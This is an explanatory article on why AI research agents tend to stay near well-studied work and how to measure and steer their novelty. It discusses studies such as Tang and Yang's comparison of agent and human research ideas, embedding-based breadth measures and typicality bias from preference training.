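# Steering AI research agents toward novel hypotheses

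## What a research agent is asked to do, and what counts as novel

A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research over many turns, using tools such as a search engine for papers, a database, and a place to write and run code. Companies and university groups have built such agents for machine learning research, where every experiment runs on a computer, and for data-heavy work in biology and materials science. People who use them often hope for a hypothesis that nobody has had before, but agents tend to stay close to well-studied work when left to choose, even if they are told to be original. Steering them means shaping the instructions, the search and the checks so that the results are both new and worthwhile.

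Agents do more work unattended than assistants do. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, describes agents as systems that break a complex objective into smaller ones and coordinate many stages of work, sometimes through specialised sub-agents.

The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the harness, builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to the tools, keeps the memory and sets the rules by which several agents share work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Changing either part makes a different agent, so *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) counted each pairing separately. It tested eight pairings, six of which used different models in the same scaffold, Claude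 Code.

### One run, from brief to report

A run starts with the brief, a person's instructions covering the goal, the scope, any exclusions and examples, and when to stop. The brief can be very short. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers. For one test, its prompt contained little more than the theme of a conference workshop on the limitations of deep learning. Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, takes an objective and a dataset. In one run described in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the objective was to find mechanisms that make certain neurons vulnerable in ageing. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. The dataset recorded gene activity in mice between 6 and 28 months old.

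Some agents also receive a seed literature, the papers they start from. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave every agent the titles and abstracts of five papers: one anchor paper and four related ones from the same research area. Most of the agents could then search for more papers.

The AI Scientist then works in four phases. First, it builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and a plan for experiments. It searches for each idea on the web and in Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and discards any that are too similar to existing work. Second, it writes code or starts from a human-supplied template, runs the experiments and takes notes after each one in the style of a lab journal. Third, it turns the notes and plots into a paper, section by section, with up to 20 rounds of literature search to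 find citations. Fourth, an automated reviewer scores the paper. The originality check therefore happens before the experiments and covers only the idea, since the later searches are for the related-work section and citations.

For the workshop test, the developers picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers without editing the text. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the developers judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

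Kosmos works in cycles instead of phases. In each cycle it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, summarizes the results in a shared structured record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, during which the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code on average. It produces three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis. Scientists cannot intervene between cycles, so the wording of the objective matters a good deal. Mitchener and colleagues found that the direction of the research was sensitive to it.

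Accounts of the workflow disagree on when the agent reads the literature. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) puts the literature review first and idea generation second. In the runs of Fei and colleagues, which averaged about 92 steps, ideas and planning come before retrieval. The order probably matters for novelty, since an agent that plans before it reads can draw only on its training and the brief.

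### Runs with a metric and runs without one

In a metric-driven run, a person has already decided what counts as better. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) defines such a task as P = (M₀, O, E_dev, E_test). M₀ is the material the agent may change, typically a codebase and its data, and O is the objective. E_dev returns scores the agent may use freely during the search, and E_test checks whether the gains carry over to held-out evidence. A candidate that raises the E_dev score but leaves the E_test score unchanged does not count as a success.

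*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) gives agents problems such as cryptanalysis and a fixed budget, and defines the result of a run as the highest score that any line of attempts reached. Novelty doesn't affect the result, so a textbook method can win.

Agents also don't seem inclined to ask whether the score is the right one. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that its agent never questioned the metric. The researchers had given it secondary metrics, explained why each one mattered downstream, and inspected the work between runs, which reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

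An open-ended run has no such score, and the agent chooses all or much of the question. Of the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues built from published papers, 30 have an explicit target and 70 have none. The agent reads what the field knew and which anomaly remained, but it can't see the published answer and gets no feedback from the environment on whether it is getting closer. The task still limits the agent's choice by naming the puzzle. Tang and Yang's agents had more freedom. They read five papers and proposed both the research question and the method.

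The two kinds of task also yield different kinds of science. When Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks by contribution, the papers that explained a mechanism or overturned a consensus were all in the open-ended group. Researchers can define a metric only when they already know what improvement would look like.

A good part of the literature calls scored tasks "open-ended", meaning that nobody knows the best solution. *Fork-and-Flush* uses the term for all thirteen of its problems, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes open-ended search with automated evaluators. Lu and colleagues use it for the mode of The AI Scientist that runs without a human-written code template. The distinction that matters for novelty is whether a person or the agent picks the question.

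### New to whom

A result can be new to the model, meaning that it was neither in the training data nor in anything the model read during the run. It can be new to the published literature, or to specialists, who also know about unpublished work such as draft manuscripts, colleagues' data, and failed experiments that never reached a journal.

The Kosmos runs include an example of each. In one, Kosmos analyzed measurements of neurons from five species and concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of highly connected cells. A preprint with that conclusion was already public, so the result was at best new to the model. Kosmos did not open the preprint, but its models may have been trained on it, so the developers repeated the run with models whose training data ended earlier and got the main results again.

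Another run used unpublished data on the chemistry of cooled mouse brains. Kosmos identified nucleotide metabolism, which makes and recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the pathway that had changed most. The group that owned the data had already reached the same conclusion, but a literature search would not have found it because their manuscript was still unpublished.

In the entorhinal run, Kosmos found that ageing neurons make less of the flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. It proposed that the exposed molecule then prompts the brain's immune cells to remove the neuron. The researchers who had made and analysed the dataset had not noticed this. Their word is good evidence that the finding was new to their own group, but weaker evidence that it was new to the field, since nobody can search every group's unpublished files.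 Unpublished knowledge is also the central issue in a dispute over an enzyme search that Claude agents ran in 2026.

Novelty in one sense does not guarantee novelty in another. A result may appear in a forgotten paper from the 1970s and still surprise every living specialist. Some studies use a much lower bar than any of these. Tang and Yang, for example, count a question or method as new if it is absent from the five seed papers.

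### A new question, a new method, a new finding

Novelty can also be in different parts of the work. One idea from Tang and Yang's agents was to test whether an AI system watching a video changes its choice of tool when the causes of events change but the irrelevant scenery does not. Judging by their titles, the idea's seed papers treat causal events in video and tool use as separate subjects, so the idea comes close to a new question.

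One example of a new method comes from a Kosmos run on proteins from the neurons of Alzheimer's patients. The neurons were already ordered by how much tau, a protein that clumps in the disease, they had accumulated. Kosmos fitted a bent line to protein data for the material around the cells and took the bend to mark when that material begins to fail. Bent-line fits are common in statistics, but the developers say that, to their knowledge, nobody had used one to date molecular events along a cellular timeline.

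The research agent Kosmos was given fabrication records for perovskite solar cells and mostly confirmed what the researchers had found, that humidity during the heating step matters most. It also reported that the current falls linearly as the vapour pressure of a solvent rises during coating. Nobody had reported that relationship before, and the researchers later confirmed it.

### Why novelty is not enough

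Novelty alone is easy to achieve. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs. A few lines of code can pick a pair at random and assert that one gene switches on the other in liver cells. Usually no paper will contain the claim and no specialist will have thought of it, but it will usually be false or uninteresting.

In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between research and discovery. They judge research by how well a system carries out the process, and discovery by whether the knowledge is new and outsiders can verify it. An agent can therefore retrieve, plan and execute competently without discovering anything.

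Correctness is easier to measure than novelty. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those drawn from the literature and only 57.9% for those that interpreted the two together. A new hypothesis is an interpretation, so the 57.9% figure is the relevant one, although it comes from a fraction of a small sample. One Kosmos report on heart scarring proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the binding site of a small regulatory RNA, but current databases list no predicted site for that RNA at that position.

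Value is harder to judge. Mitchener and colleagues attribute much of the low figure to a tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance, and they know of no reliable automatic way to check whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) treats judging which gaps will lead to substantial advances as part of research. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that delegating to AI flattens a field's "difficulty profile" and makes the few far-reaching questions harder to pick out.

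Scaffolds sometimes split novelty, correctness and value across separate prompts. Tang and Yang rebuilt Co-Scientist, a system in which hypotheses compete in a tournament, from its published description. In their version, the reviewing prompt includes scores for novelty, correctness, feasibility and testability. The ranking prompt, which is used to pick the winners, replaces correctness with significance, so neither prompt covers all three.

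### Embeddings and cosine distance

To measure how close an idea is to earlier work, most researchers start with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a graph, and the angle between two arrows shows how far apart the texts are in meaning.

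Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, none with a readable label, but two labeled dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the horizontal axis stands for solar cells and the vertical axis for humidity. A paper on the efficiency of solar cells sits at (1, 0), a paper on humidity in solar-cell factories at (0.8, 0.6), and a paper on humidity in grain stores at (0, 1). The arrows from the origin to these points all have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The cosine distance is 1 minus that cosine.

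| Pair of papers | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and factory humidity | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Factory humidity and grain stores | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency and grain stores | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 |

Arrows that point the same way have distance 0, and arrows at right angles have distance 1. If the arrows don't have length 1, we first divide the sum by both lengths so that only direction counts. The same calculation gives a text's distance from a group of texts, using the group's average. The average of the two solar-cell papers is (0.9, 0.3), and the grain paper's distance from it is about 0.68.

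The format of a text can distort these distances, since an agent's proposal and a journal abstract read differently even when they are about the same thing. Tang and Yang therefore had a language model extract the research question and the method from every idea and every paper, and embedded only those. Even then, cosine distance measures only how unusual the subject matter is, so truth and value have to be tested separately. "Humidity raises the output of solar cells" and "humidity lowers the output of solar cells" will usually lie close together, though they contradict each other, while the random pair of genes may lie far from everything.

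Steering starts with a baseline measurement of how close an agent stays to known work. Without one, nobody can tell whether a new instruction has changed anything. The next step is to diagnose why the agent stays close to known work, because the brief and the organisation of the search have to address those causes. The resulting hypotheses then need to be checked against earlier work, published and unpublished, and a person has to supervise the run and judge what it produced.

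## How to tell whether an agent is staying near well-studied work

A single proposal rarely shows whether an agent is staying near known work. It may look original even if fifty more runs of the same agent would produce only variations on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that the usual novelty ratings score one candidate at a time, whether the score comes from a model, a panel of people or a search for the nearest paper. Such ratings can stay high while the agent's ideas become less varied. Detecting the problem requires comparing a batch of the agent's ideas with a comparable batch of human work.

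Tang and Yang made that comparison on a large scale. The first version of their paper covered 37,802 ideas, all from AI and machine learning. The revised version covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from physics to sociology. The figures below come from the revised version unless attributed to the first.

### How the comparison works

Tang and Yang first divided the literature into research areas by grouping papers with similar reference lists, since papers that cite the same references tend to address related problems. They gave less weight to very common references, such as the paper behind a popular optimisation method. They kept 155 areas that had papers in every year from 2020 to 2025 and drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers from them.

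Each seed set was given to five scaffolds. The simplest, a zero-shot baseline, calls the model once and takes its answer. The AI Scientist revises its idea over five rounds of self-criticism. ResearchAgent develops a problem, then a method, then an experiment. Agent Laboratory has a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan. The fifth, the rebuilt Co-Scientist, runs a tournament of hypotheses. Every scaffold was run with four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-35B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was run only on a random sample of seed sets from 2022 because of budget limits.

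Agents with a search tool could find only papers from before a cut-off date, so they couldn't look up what people did next. To represent human research, Tang and Yang used papers from the same areas and "follow-on" papers, which are later papers that cite at least one of the five seed papers.

One seed set dealt with long-range connections in graph data, and two of its papers introduced methods built on random walks and on polynomials. Given this set, Gemma-4-31B proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN across the five scaffolds. All five proposals reuse the random walks, the polynomials or both.

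### The four measures

Exploration breadth is the average cosine distance between all pairs in a batch. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, each scaled to length 1,

breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

The three papers on solar cells and humidity in the earlier example lie 0.2, 0.4 and 1 apart, so their breadth is 0.53.

Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the centre of its seed literature. Tang and Yang add up the five seed embeddings and scale the sum to length 1 to get the centre c. They then compute 1 − e · c, where e is the embedding of an idea or follow-on paper.

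Frontier alignment is the share of next year's popular topics that a batch covers. The frontier is the most frequent 10% of keywords in the field's papers from the following year, excluding the follow-on papers being compared. If the frontier has 200 keywords and the batch's keywords include 57 of them, the alignment is 28.5%. Larger batches cover more keywords, so a fair comparison needs batches of similar size.

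The fourth measure is a stand-in for scientific impact. A paper's citation score is log(1 + citations) minus the average of that quantity for the other papers from the same area and year, so an average paper scores about 0. Ideas have no citations, so each idea gets the mean score of the 20 most similar human papers in its area published no later than the seed year.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
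|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier alignment | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Potential impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The agents score lower on all four. Their breadth is only about 8% below the human figure, but their distance from the seeds is about 21% shorter. Of the ideas they propose, 90.4% include a method that is absent from the five seed papers, while only 10.5% include a research question that is absent from them.

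The absolute values mean little outside this set-up. In the first version, which used a narrower set of papers but the same embedding model, the distances from the seeds were about 0.08 for ideas and 0.12 for follow-on papers. A reader who measures 0.3 for another agent can't interpret it without a human batch processed the same way.

### Far from the seeds and close together

Agent Laboratory prompts the model for an idea "unlike anything seen before" and tells it on every turn to make the new output very different from the previous one. These instructions seem to move its ideas further from their seeds. The distance is 0.382, the largest of any scaffold and close to the human figure of 0.410. But Agent Laboratory's breadth is 0.541, the lowest of the five.

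An agent's runs can all move away from their starting points and still end up in the same place. Anyone who checks only the distance from the seeds would mistake this convergence for exploration. Suppose one run starts from papers on the efficiency of solar cells, at (1, 0), and another from papers on humidity in grain stores, at (0, 1). Both then propose a study of humidity in solar-cell factories, at (0.8, 0.6). The ideas have moved 0.2 and 0.4 from their seeds, but the breadth of the pair is 0 because the two ideas are the same. If both runs had restated their seeds, the distance would have been 0 and the breadth 1.

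*IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to get models past their first associations, reports a similar result outside science. Specific briefs and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel and rarer, but all the models' ideas stayed in the same area, mostly digital technology. The section on writing instructions discusses whether better ones can fix this.

The gaps also differ a good deal by field, so a result from one field is a poor guide to another. Mathematics is the only field where the agents score higher than people on breadth, but their lead of 0.008 is negligible, and they still stay closer to their seeds than mathematicians do. In biology the breadth gap is typical (0.028), but the distance gap is the largest of all 12 fields (0.088). In medicine the agents move almost as far from their seeds as people do, but they miss more of next year's keywords than in any other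 field.

Larger models don't do reliably better. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five, trails the human papers by 2.8 percentage points on frontier alignment, and Gemma-4-31B trails by 13.1. GPT-5.4's ideas are closer on average to the centre of their area than any other model's (0.303, compared with 0.362 for human papers), though this result comes only from the 2022 sample.

### Weak points of the study

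Published papers are a filtered baseline because researchers drop many of their ideas and reviewers reject papers that repeat earlier ones. The literature is therefore probably more varied than the ideas researchers started with. Tang and Yang compared it with nearly everything the agents produced, since 94.4% of the runs counted as valid. Comparing unfiltered ideas from both humans and AI would be fairer. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) did this for product ideas. The AI's ideas scored higher on average for customers' intent to buy and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. They were still less diverse than the human ideas, and the difference ranged from small to very large depending on the study and the measure. Filtering therefore probably doesn't explain the whole diversity gap between agents and published papers, although product ideas are very different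 from hypotheses in biology.

The distance comparison favours people for other reasons. A follow-on paper needs to cite only one of the five seeds, perhaps in passing, but its distance is measured from the centre of all five. It could also draw on work that appeared after the agents' cut-off date. The agents' distances are short partly because the agents were following instructions to stay close. ResearchAgent's prompt has instructions to build on the existing studies and keep the target paper as the focal point, and the zero-shot prompt calls for an idea grounded in the literature it presents.

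Breadth has a smaller problem of the same kind. It is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in an area, including pairs that different agents wrote from the same five papers, and the human batch has no such pairs. Tang and Yang also compared each text's distance from the centre of its area and got the same ordering, 0.340 for ideas and 0.362 for papers. That check adds little, because both measures depend on the length L of the average embedding. In a large batch, the mean distance between pairs is about 1 − L² and the mean distance from the centre is 1 − L, so a breadth of 0.554 already implies a centre distance of about 0.33.

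The cut-off date limits what an agent can search for, but a model from 2026 may well have been trained on the papers that followed a seed set from 2021. Tang and Yang argue that this makes their results conservative, since a model trained on later papers should match them better. That argument is convincing for frontier alignment. But training on later papers could also explain GPT-5.4's good score on potential impact (0.472, against 0.464 for the human papers), because all its seeds dated from 2022.

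The impact measure is the weakest of the four. When Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers, the score of a paper's neighbours had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the paper's own citations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their comparison also uses real citations for the human follow-on papers but neighbours' scores for the agents' ideas. An average paper scores about 0, so the agents' score of 0.387 puts their ideas near papers with above-average citations. "Lower impact" here means lower than the follow-on papers, which were unusually well cited.

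Neither frontier alignment nor exploration distance directly tests novelty. Frontier alignment favors ideas that match the topics that become popular the following year, so a hypothesis that nobody takes up for a decade would score badly, however original it was. Exploration distance can give a high score to an unoriginal idea, since an idea can be far from five seed papers and still belong to another well-studied area.

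### A measurement without embeddings

Two of these doubts, about embeddings and about small models, are easier to settle with a different method. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by type in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired it. They then asked nine models to propose a new idea from each set of earlier papers. A language model labelled every idea, human or machine, with one of seven reasons for doing the study and one of seven kinds of method.

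The most common reason given for the models' ideas was that two lines of work were disconnected and should be bridged. This reason accounted for 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas, compared with 12.1% of the human ones. Synthesis or unification was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of ideas, depending on the model, and in 5.1% of the human ideas. The human ideas were spread more evenly over other reasons, such as a missing explanation, an overlooked risk or a claim whose scope nobody had tested.

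The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the narrowing isn't confined to small models. Gemini came closest to the human mix of reasons, but more than a third of its ideas would still have to change category to match that mix. Individual ideas could be quite good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 on a 0-to-3 scale for how specific an idea is about the bottleneck it addresses, and the human papers scored 2.56.

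Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given and so encouraged ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas were also reconstructed from finished articles, so the publication filter applies here too.

### Repetition, and the trouble with thresholds

A simpler sign of a narrow search is that the agent runs out of new ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) gave an early demonstration. Its agent generated 4,000 short ideas, but only 200 remained after removing every idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. The share of new ideas fell with each batch and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off, so further generation produced mostly repeats. The models of 2024 are well out of date, but plotting distinct ideas against total ideas generated is still useful for any agent.

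Such a curve can flatten before the agent runs out of ideas, and the level at which it flattens depends on the threshold. Suppose that 1 in 100 pairs of truly different ideas exceeds the threshold by chance. Once the agent has 200 distinct ideas on file, another different idea has to stay below the threshold in all 200 comparisons to count as new. If the chance matches are independent, the probability of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

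Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,000 open-ended queries from real users for *Artificial Hivemind*. They found that a model repeats itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers, though this claim is disputed. In their main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which the researchers described as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, compared with around 0.1 for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts.

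Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will exceed that baseline, since they share a topic, a length and a tone. They compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In the original experiment, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The effect is therefore smaller than the original baseline suggested, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is still two to three times as high as for answers that express different ideas.

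They also read the metaphors for time themselves, or had a model do so. In a set of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread across rarer metaphors. It is not known whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that most came from language models.

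In the first version of their study, Tang and Yang looked for the same overlap in research ideas. Within one research area, ideas from different models or different scaffolds had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.84, nearly the same as ideas from a single model. Human papers in the area had a similarity of 0.77. This comparison has a human baseline, so it avoids the main objection to *Artificial Hivemind*, but it also has the weaknesses of using published papers.

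### Scientists who use AI

Human research that relies on AI tools narrows in a similar way. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that applied AI methods. They embedded the papers, drew comparable batches from the AI and non-AI groups, and measured how widely each batch spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

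Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower, and the work moved toward topics with plenty of data.

This evidence about research agents is indirect because most of the papers used conventional machine learning, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, and people chose the questions. The design also can't fully separate cause from selection, since scientists can apply these methods only where large datasets already exist. A research agent that works from public databases faces the same limit, so the finding is at least a reason to compare the agent's topics with those that have the most data.

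### A check on an agent's own ideas

A small version of these measurements takes an embedding model, a few lines of code and perhaps an afternoon of reading.

1. Run the unchanged brief at least 30 times in fresh sessions and keep one idea from each, including the weak ones. An agent that can see its earlier ideas will try to avoid them, which hides the repetition.

2. Collect about the same number of human ideas for the same brief. Rough ideas that colleagues wrote without AI are best. Later papers that cite the seed literature will do, with the caveat that they have survived peer review.

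3. Have one model reduce every text to a sentence on the question and a sentence on the method, using the same prompt for both batches and for the seeds. Then embed the results.

4. Compute the breadth of each batch and the average distance of each from the centre of the seeds. Thirty ideas make 435 pairs, but each idea appears in 29 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. To see how uncertain the breadth is, redraw 30 ideas at random with repeats allowed, leave out pairs that match an idea with itself, and recompute. A few hundred redraws show the range.

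5. Read 20 or so pairs of ideas that are clearly different and note their similarity scores. If many of them exceed 0.8, then 0.8 is too low a threshold for duplicates. With a better one, plot the number of distinct ideas against the number generated.

6. Write down the main target of each idea, such as the gene, the material or the algorithm, and count how often each occurs. Then look up how many papers mention each target, and do the same for a random sample of other targets that the brief would have allowed.

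The effective number of ideas, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for the metaphors, summarizes the counts in step 6 as a single figure. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each target's share of the ideas. If 20 of 30 ideas concern one gene and two other genes have 5 each, the result is 2.4, so the batch is about as varied as one split evenly between two or three genes.

If both breadth and distance are well below those of the human batch, the agent is probably producing variations on its seeds. Normal distance with low breadth is the Agent Laboratory pattern, and reading five or six of the ideas will usually show where they have converged. Paper counts can reveal a problem that the embeddings miss. Thirty ideas about thirty famous genes can have high breadth and an effective number of 30, even though every gene is already heavily studied. If the agent's typical target has 4,000 papers and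 a random eligible one has 40, the agent is staying near well-studied work whatever its breadth.

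## Why models default to familiar problems

When an agent's typical target has a hundred times as many papers as a random eligible one, the cause could be the model's training, the brief, or how the scaffold chooses among candidates. Each calls for a different remedy. Researchers have proposed five causes, but most of the evidence for them is correlational. Only a few studies changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

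### A lopsided literature

Models learn from a scientific literature that already concentrates on a few subjects. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 sources of data on human genes and found that 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. Genes already reported on by 1991 make up 16% of the total but still account for 49% of the literature of 2015.

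Research attention does follow a gene's importance to some extent. The most-studied genes are around three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, such as links to human traits, but they get about 13 times the attention. Fifteen physical and biological features of a gene, including its length and how much RNA it makes in the liver, predict its number of publications with a rank correlation of 0.61. Biologists had long suspected that these features make a gene easier to study with traditional methods, so the literature partly reflects which genes were once easier to study.

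Newer methods haven't corrected the imbalance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that little-known genes often turn up as hits in large-scale experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarize and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers studying the new disease also ignored genes flagged by genome-wide data unless the genes were already well studied. An agent that reads only the papers will therefore see fewer obscure genes than one that reads the full tables of results.

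*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of gene knowledge, found that models were much more accurate on genes that get a lot of research attention. It attributes this to those genes appearing more often in training data, which is plausible but untested. Well-studied genes also tend to have meaningful names that help a model guess, while obscure ones often have only a code. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rank a gene higher the more entries it has in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants. *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (2024) found that six of the ten genes named most often by GPT-4, now long out of date, were not the diagnosis of any patient in the data.

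Citations show a similar bias. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the median paper a model cites has between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the fields tested has 50 to 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias because it includes only references that turned out to exist, and models probably recall famous papers more accurately. People also cite famous papers more than typical ones.

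In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues hid the citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose popular and older papers more often than the human writers had in the same places. The difference was larger where a citation served as a contrast, since human writers more often used recent, niche work there. The result on age is less secure than the one on popularity, because *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models favored highly cited papers but also more recent ones.

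*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) comes closest to isolating a cause. It showed models a random selection of real papers, hid the signs of prestige and allowed only a few citations. Models from different companies shared preferences that the study did not detect in experts who saw the same papers. The text of the papers was enough to predict the models' choices, so their preferences don't depend on visible citation counts or search results. However, the experiment covers only one topic and can't show where the preferences came from. Testing the role of training data directly would require training two models on collections that differ only in how often they mention certain genes or papers.

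### Preference training and typicality bias

After training a model to predict text, developers usually tune it on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters like familiar-sounding text for its own sake, and that tuning on such ratings narrows what the model produces. They call the raters' preference typicality bias.

Their derivation starts with the reward r that an answer y to a prompt x receives:

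r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model (the model before tuning). Typical text has a high probability, so a positive α means raters reward typicality. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Tuning looks for a new model π with a high average reward that doesn't stray too far from the base model. It maximizes

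E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers, and β sets the penalty for straying. Combining the two terms gives −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))]. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β).

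Now we can insert the formula for r. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref to the power α/β, and ε(x) cancels because it is the same for all answers. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good hypotheses, and α equals β, so that γ is 2:

| Hypothesis about | Base probability | Squared | Divided by the total, 0.46 |
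|---|---|---|---|
| A famous gene | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| A less known gene | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| An obscure gene | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In 50 runs, the obscure gene would come up about once instead of five times. It would regain its original odds against the famous one if its hypothesis were better, with a true reward higher by β ln 6, or about 1.8β. But raters can seldom tell which of three untested hypotheses is best, so research ideas are probably often nearly tied, and typicality then determines which one the model favors.

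To check that α is positive, Zhang's team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

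This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The link between biased ratings and a narrower model is derived mathematically. An experiment could test it by tuning the same model twice, with the bias removed from one set of ratings.

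Tuning doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models tuned on example answers can produce output that is less or more varied than the data they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. But it accepts that preference training reduces variety, and notes that collecting more ratings doesn't remove typicality bias.

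The power γ strengthens whatever the base model already favors, rather than adding its own preference for famous genes. Preference training would therefore amplify the bias a model picks up from a lopsided literature. But the rarer answers aren't lost, since *Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing just by changing the prompt.

### Papers and examples in the prompt

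A model may also anchor on the material it is given. Tang and Yang's agents rarely proposed a research question that wasn't already in their seed papers. Anchoring could explain this, but some prompts told the agents to build on those papers, and every agent had seed papers, so there was no comparison group without them. A causal test would give agents the same brief with different seed papers.

*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* moved genes through 50 positions in a list of candidates and found that placing a gene later caused the model to rank it lower. An agent that receives a list of possible targets may therefore favor the ones at the top, which are often the best known. Shuffling the list between runs would show whether it does.

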